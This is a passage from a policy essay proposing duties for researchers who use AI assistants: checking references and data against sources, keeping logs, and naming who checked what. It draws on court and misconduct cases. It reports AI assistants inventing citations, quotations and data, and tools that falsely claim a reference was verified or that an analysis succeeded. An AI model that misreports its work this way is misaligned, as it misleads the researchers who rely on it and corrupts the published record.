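5. Disclose what the assistant did and which of its output nobody checked.
6. Name who checked what.

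An author can confirm that a source exists by opening its record in a library catalogue, in an index or on the publisher's site and comparing the title, authors and year with the reference. Recognising the names is not enough, and neither is asking the assistant, as Schwartz did. The duty should cover every reference, including those that came from a colleague or an old draft. Authors would then not have to remember which ones a chatbot supplied, and nobody would have to prove that AI was involved.

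The second duty is becoming more important. Elrod notes that hallucinations in court papers are now often false quotations from real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases. All of Howe's authorities would have passed a check that they existed.

The third duty would have exposed the fabrication in the data case, because a researcher who looked for the assistant's numbers in the original file would not have found them. A chat log in which the assistant reports success does not count as a record, because the model wrote it. Output from code counts if somebody ran the code on the original file. For interview quotations, the researcher needs the recording, at least until someone has compared the quotations with it. Spector-Bagdady cites reports that Whisper, OpenAI's transcription tool, made up parts of conversations between doctors and patients, including treatments.

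Researchers had reason to check where their data came from before chatbots were common. In 2020 *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published papers on drugs and Covid-19 that supposedly drew on records from 671 hospitals. The World Health Organization paused clinical trials in response. The lead authors later admitted that they had neither accessed nor reviewed the data. According to Spector-Bagdady, the data were entirely fabricated.

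AACOM's template policy is a reasonable start for logs. It encourages researchers to record the tools, the prompts and how they used the outputs. The date, the model version and whether search was on also matter, because models fabricate at such different rates in different settings. Logs can contain participants' confidential answers, so a team should decide at the start where to store them and when to delete them. Similarly, the National Archives' *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* allows US federal agencies to dispose of AI-related federal records only on an approved schedule. A researcher who deletes a chat on a date fixed in advance has an innocent explanation for its absence.

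### How much checking is enough

Under Opinion 512, how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. For research, the best guide is how much relies on the item being checked.

| What depends on the item | Minimum check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | Open the record and read the abstract | The two references in the background case |
| A step in the argument | Read the passage that supports it | A paper cited to justify a drug dose |
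| A finding | Read the full source, with a second person comparing what the first one extracted | The 100 studies in the review case |
| A reported measurement or statistic | Repeat the calculation from the original file | The numbers in the data case |

Even the lightest check is worth doing. Suppose an assistant supplies 50 references, each with a 1 percent chance of not existing, and the author checks none of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that the list contains at least one invented reference is

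1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

A check that catches 95 percent of inventions lowers the risk for each reference to 0.05 percent. The chance that at least one gets through is then

1 − 0.9995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.025.

An author may reasonably think of 1 percent as a small risk, yet the unchecked list is wrong about two times in five.

Independence means that one invented reference doesn't change the chance of another. That assumption is probably false, because assistants do worse on some subjects than on others, as GPT-4o did in the test that Resnik and Hosseini cite. Suppose that nine in ten lists are on well-covered subjects and contain no invented references, while each reference in the tenth list has a 10 percent chance of being invented. The average risk per reference is still 1 percent. Only about 10 percent of lists then contain an invented reference, but those lists contain about five each.

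A weak check can also miss many invented references. An author who accepts any reference with familiar names will miss every invented one that uses the names of researchers they know. So an author who finds one invented reference should assume there are more and check the rest of the list by a stricter method.

Checking a sample is a weak safeguard when a finding depends on every item, though clustering also makes it tempting. If the author in the review case opened 20 of the 100 studies at random, they would have about a 68 percent chance of finding at least one of the 5 that do not exist. A 95 percent chance would require opening 45. At that point it makes more sense to open all 100, which a reviewer should do anyway.

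### Software that checks references

Looking up titles is repetitive, so software should do most of it. Several publishers already screen submissions. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* offers a checker, PelAIkan, that he developed from his database of court cases.

These programs wrongly flag real works that the databases lack, such as old books, theses and articles in smaller languages, and real works cited with garbled details. They also miss some fabricated references, for example when a false title is paired with the identifier of a real article.

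Even a fairly accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 95 percent of invented references but also flags 5 percent of real ones. In the same list of 50 references, it will flag on average about 0.5 inventions and 2.5 real works, so roughly five alarms in six will be false. An author who deletes every flagged reference will remove mostly good ones, and an editor who treats an alarm as proof will mostly accuse innocent people. The *Lancet* audit did much better, but only because its team did not rely on a single automatic check.

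A second checker helps only if it catches fabricated references that the first one misses. If two checkers each catch 95 percent of fabricated references and their errors are independent, together they would miss one in 400. But two programs that search the same index may both miss the same one in 20.

Software is less reliable at judging whether a source supports a claim, because that usually takes a language model, which can make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. For now, a program can look up references and a person can check the ones it flags, but a person should read any source that a finding depends on. Before relying on a checker, a team can test it on a list of real references with some made-up ones mixed in.

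### Dividing the checks among co-authors

A court can identify who signed a brief, but a paper may have 12 authors who are all responsible for it. If each author looked up all 60 references, they would do 720 searches and gain little over having two careful people do it. But the references go unchecked if every author assumes that someone else has looked them up.

The sixth duty solves this by requiring a named checker for every item. The person who took a reference from the assistant can confirm that it exists, but somebody else should read the source if a finding depends on it. The corresponding author confirms that every item has a named checker. The other authors may then rely on those checkers unless they have a reason for doubt, such as a study in their own narrow field that none of them has heard of.

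A statement at the end of a paper might read: "R.K. opened the records of all 62 references. L.M. read the 14 sources cited in the discussion and reran the analysis from the instrument files. An AI assistant drafted the second paragraph of the introduction, and nobody read the full texts of the four articles cited there." Publishing the last sentence would be slightly embarrassing, which may prompt someone to read the four articles.

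Naming checkers also makes it easier to match the penalty to the fault. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities but fined only two of them. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. A middle author who trusted a named checker is in a similar position, and a university can treat co-authors differently, as in the University of Hong Kong case.

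Professors may assign all the checking to students and then blame them. A supervisor should therefore open a few sources from the student's list and sign for that check. This takes ten minutes, and the supervisor would also learn whether the student knows how to check sources.

### What a breach would prove

Under ORI's guidance, recklessness requires indifference to a known risk, not just a departure from accepted practice. Skipping one of the six duties is therefore not misconduct by itself. But a signed statement about AI-invented references can show that the author knew of the risk, and a named entry shows which author knew.

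Compliance should help an author just as much. Suppose a checker wrongly passed an invented reference with a real identifier, and the author's record shows the date and result of the check. That record supports a claim of honest error, because the author took a reasonable precaution that failed. It could also affect the penalty, since an author without a record has only their own word as evidence, and the health rule requires respondents to prove any mitigating factors they raise. The Office of Research Integrity reproduces this provision in its guidance on state of mind.

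Committees could also use the standard to judge what accepted practice is, once enough institutions or funders had adopted it. Ankura advises institutions to give clear guidance on human verification and documentation, partly to give committees a more reliable reference point. A list of duties would be even more useful in Denmark, where the board has to distinguish ordinary from gross negligence. The board could hardly find gross negligence if an author had done everything on the list, but an author who had done none of it would have difficulty defending their conduct.

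### Evidence, lesser offence or condition of submission

Institutions could use the standard in three ways. The easiest is to use it as evidence in misconduct cases, which needs no new rule. But this use helps only after someone has made an allegation, and only when the invented material counts as data. In the United States, it would not address the background case.

A university could instead make failure to check a separate offence, less serious than misconduct. Spector-Bagdady proposes something close to this, and it would cover the background case without any dispute about the meaning of "data". But universities would need procedures for many small cases, and they would mostly hear about authors whose unchecked references happened to be false. Committees might also settle for the lesser charge when a researcher had invented data but this was difficult to prove.

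Third, a journal or funder could make the standard a condition of submission, asking every author for the statement of checks and returning manuscripts that lacked it. Nobody would have to prove an author's state of mind, and lucky and unlucky authors would face the same requirement. The standard would also apply before readers saw the paper.

The Fifth Circuit considered and rejected a similar rule, which would have required lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text for accuracy. Many of the 13 public comments objected that lawyers already had a duty to file accurate papers, and the court posted a reminder instead. But Florida changed its court rules in 2026 to require filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library.

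The objection to the Fifth Circuit's draft is weaker for research. Lawyers already had Rule 11 and a long line of decisions on what a reasonable inquiry is. Authors have a general responsibility for their papers, but few rules spell out what they must check. Journals should also avoid a flaw in the draft, which did not require lawyers to certify accuracy if they certified that they had not used AI. Florida's wording applies to every citation, whatever its origin.

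A due diligence standard is best used mainly as a condition of submission. This produces the evidence that a misconduct committee would later need, and the lesser offence could then be reserved for authors who sign a false statement or ignore repeated warnings. Journals could also copy two features of Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A party that wants sanctions must normally first give its opponent 21 days to withdraw the faulty filing. An author who promptly corrects an invented reference should get similar protection, especially if nobody else had noticed it. Rule 11 also requires an order that imposes a sanction to describe the conduct and explain the basis for the penalty. The same requirement would improve many retraction notices.

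### Objections to the standard

The duties would be hardest on small teams and early-career researchers. If searching for a reference takes a minute, checking 50 takes 50 minutes. If 15 of them support part of the argument and each takes ten minutes to read, that adds two and a half hours. A large laboratory can share this work, but a doctoral student writing alone has to do it all, perhaps without a subscription to half the journals. Journals can reduce the burden by letting authors run the screening software free before they submit, and university librarians can help with hard-to-find sources. The remaining hours are mostly reading that the author should have done anyway. Two people reviewing 400 trials would have a harder time, but they could choose a narrower question if they cannot read them all.

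A second worry is that people will sign without checking. Heather Hersh's record supports it. In June 2025, after a magistrate judge had found that she acted recklessly in another case, she swore that her firm had taken measures to reinforce professional standards, including discussions about diligence. About three months later she filed the brief with the 16 fabricated quotations. An editor can't test a general promise like hers, but could test an entry that gives a name, a date and a particular set of sources by picking three of the sources and asking the named person what they contain. Journals would have to do this for a random share of papers, or the statement would become a formality.

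AI tools may also become reliable enough to make some checks unnecessary. If an assistant invented one reference in 2,000, an unchecked list of 50 would have a 2.5 percent chance of containing an invented reference, the same as the checked list in the earlier example. Some systems that choose citations from a supplied list may be close to this rate. When independent tests show that a tool is this reliable, journals could drop the first duty for references it supplies. They should be slower to drop the second, because a real source can still be misquoted.

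Agents, by contrast, produce analyses too long for anyone to read. Researchers can still meet the third duty, because it depends on records and doesn't require reading every line of code. They can run the agent's program on a small dataset with a known answer, or recompute the main figures separately from the original file.

The most serious objection is that the standard shifts blame from the companies that make the tools to the people who use them. Ganguly, Johri and colleagues (2025) found that American university guidance already does this. Courts have done so too. Howe lost his fee over his use of a program from one of the best-known legal publishers, and the ruling imposed nothing on the vendor.

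Part of the answer is that authors are the only people who can stop a false reference from entering their own papers. That justifies a duty to check, but it does not excuse a company whose product falsely reports that it has verified a reference. A committee or journal should count such a report in the author's favour. Toolmakers can also take steps that authors cannot. For example, they could publish how often their tools fabricate material in each subject, and design the tools to mark references they have not looked up and to leave numbers blank when they could not open the source file. An individual researcher has little power to demand these measures, but a university that buys an assistant for thousands of staff can write them into the contract.
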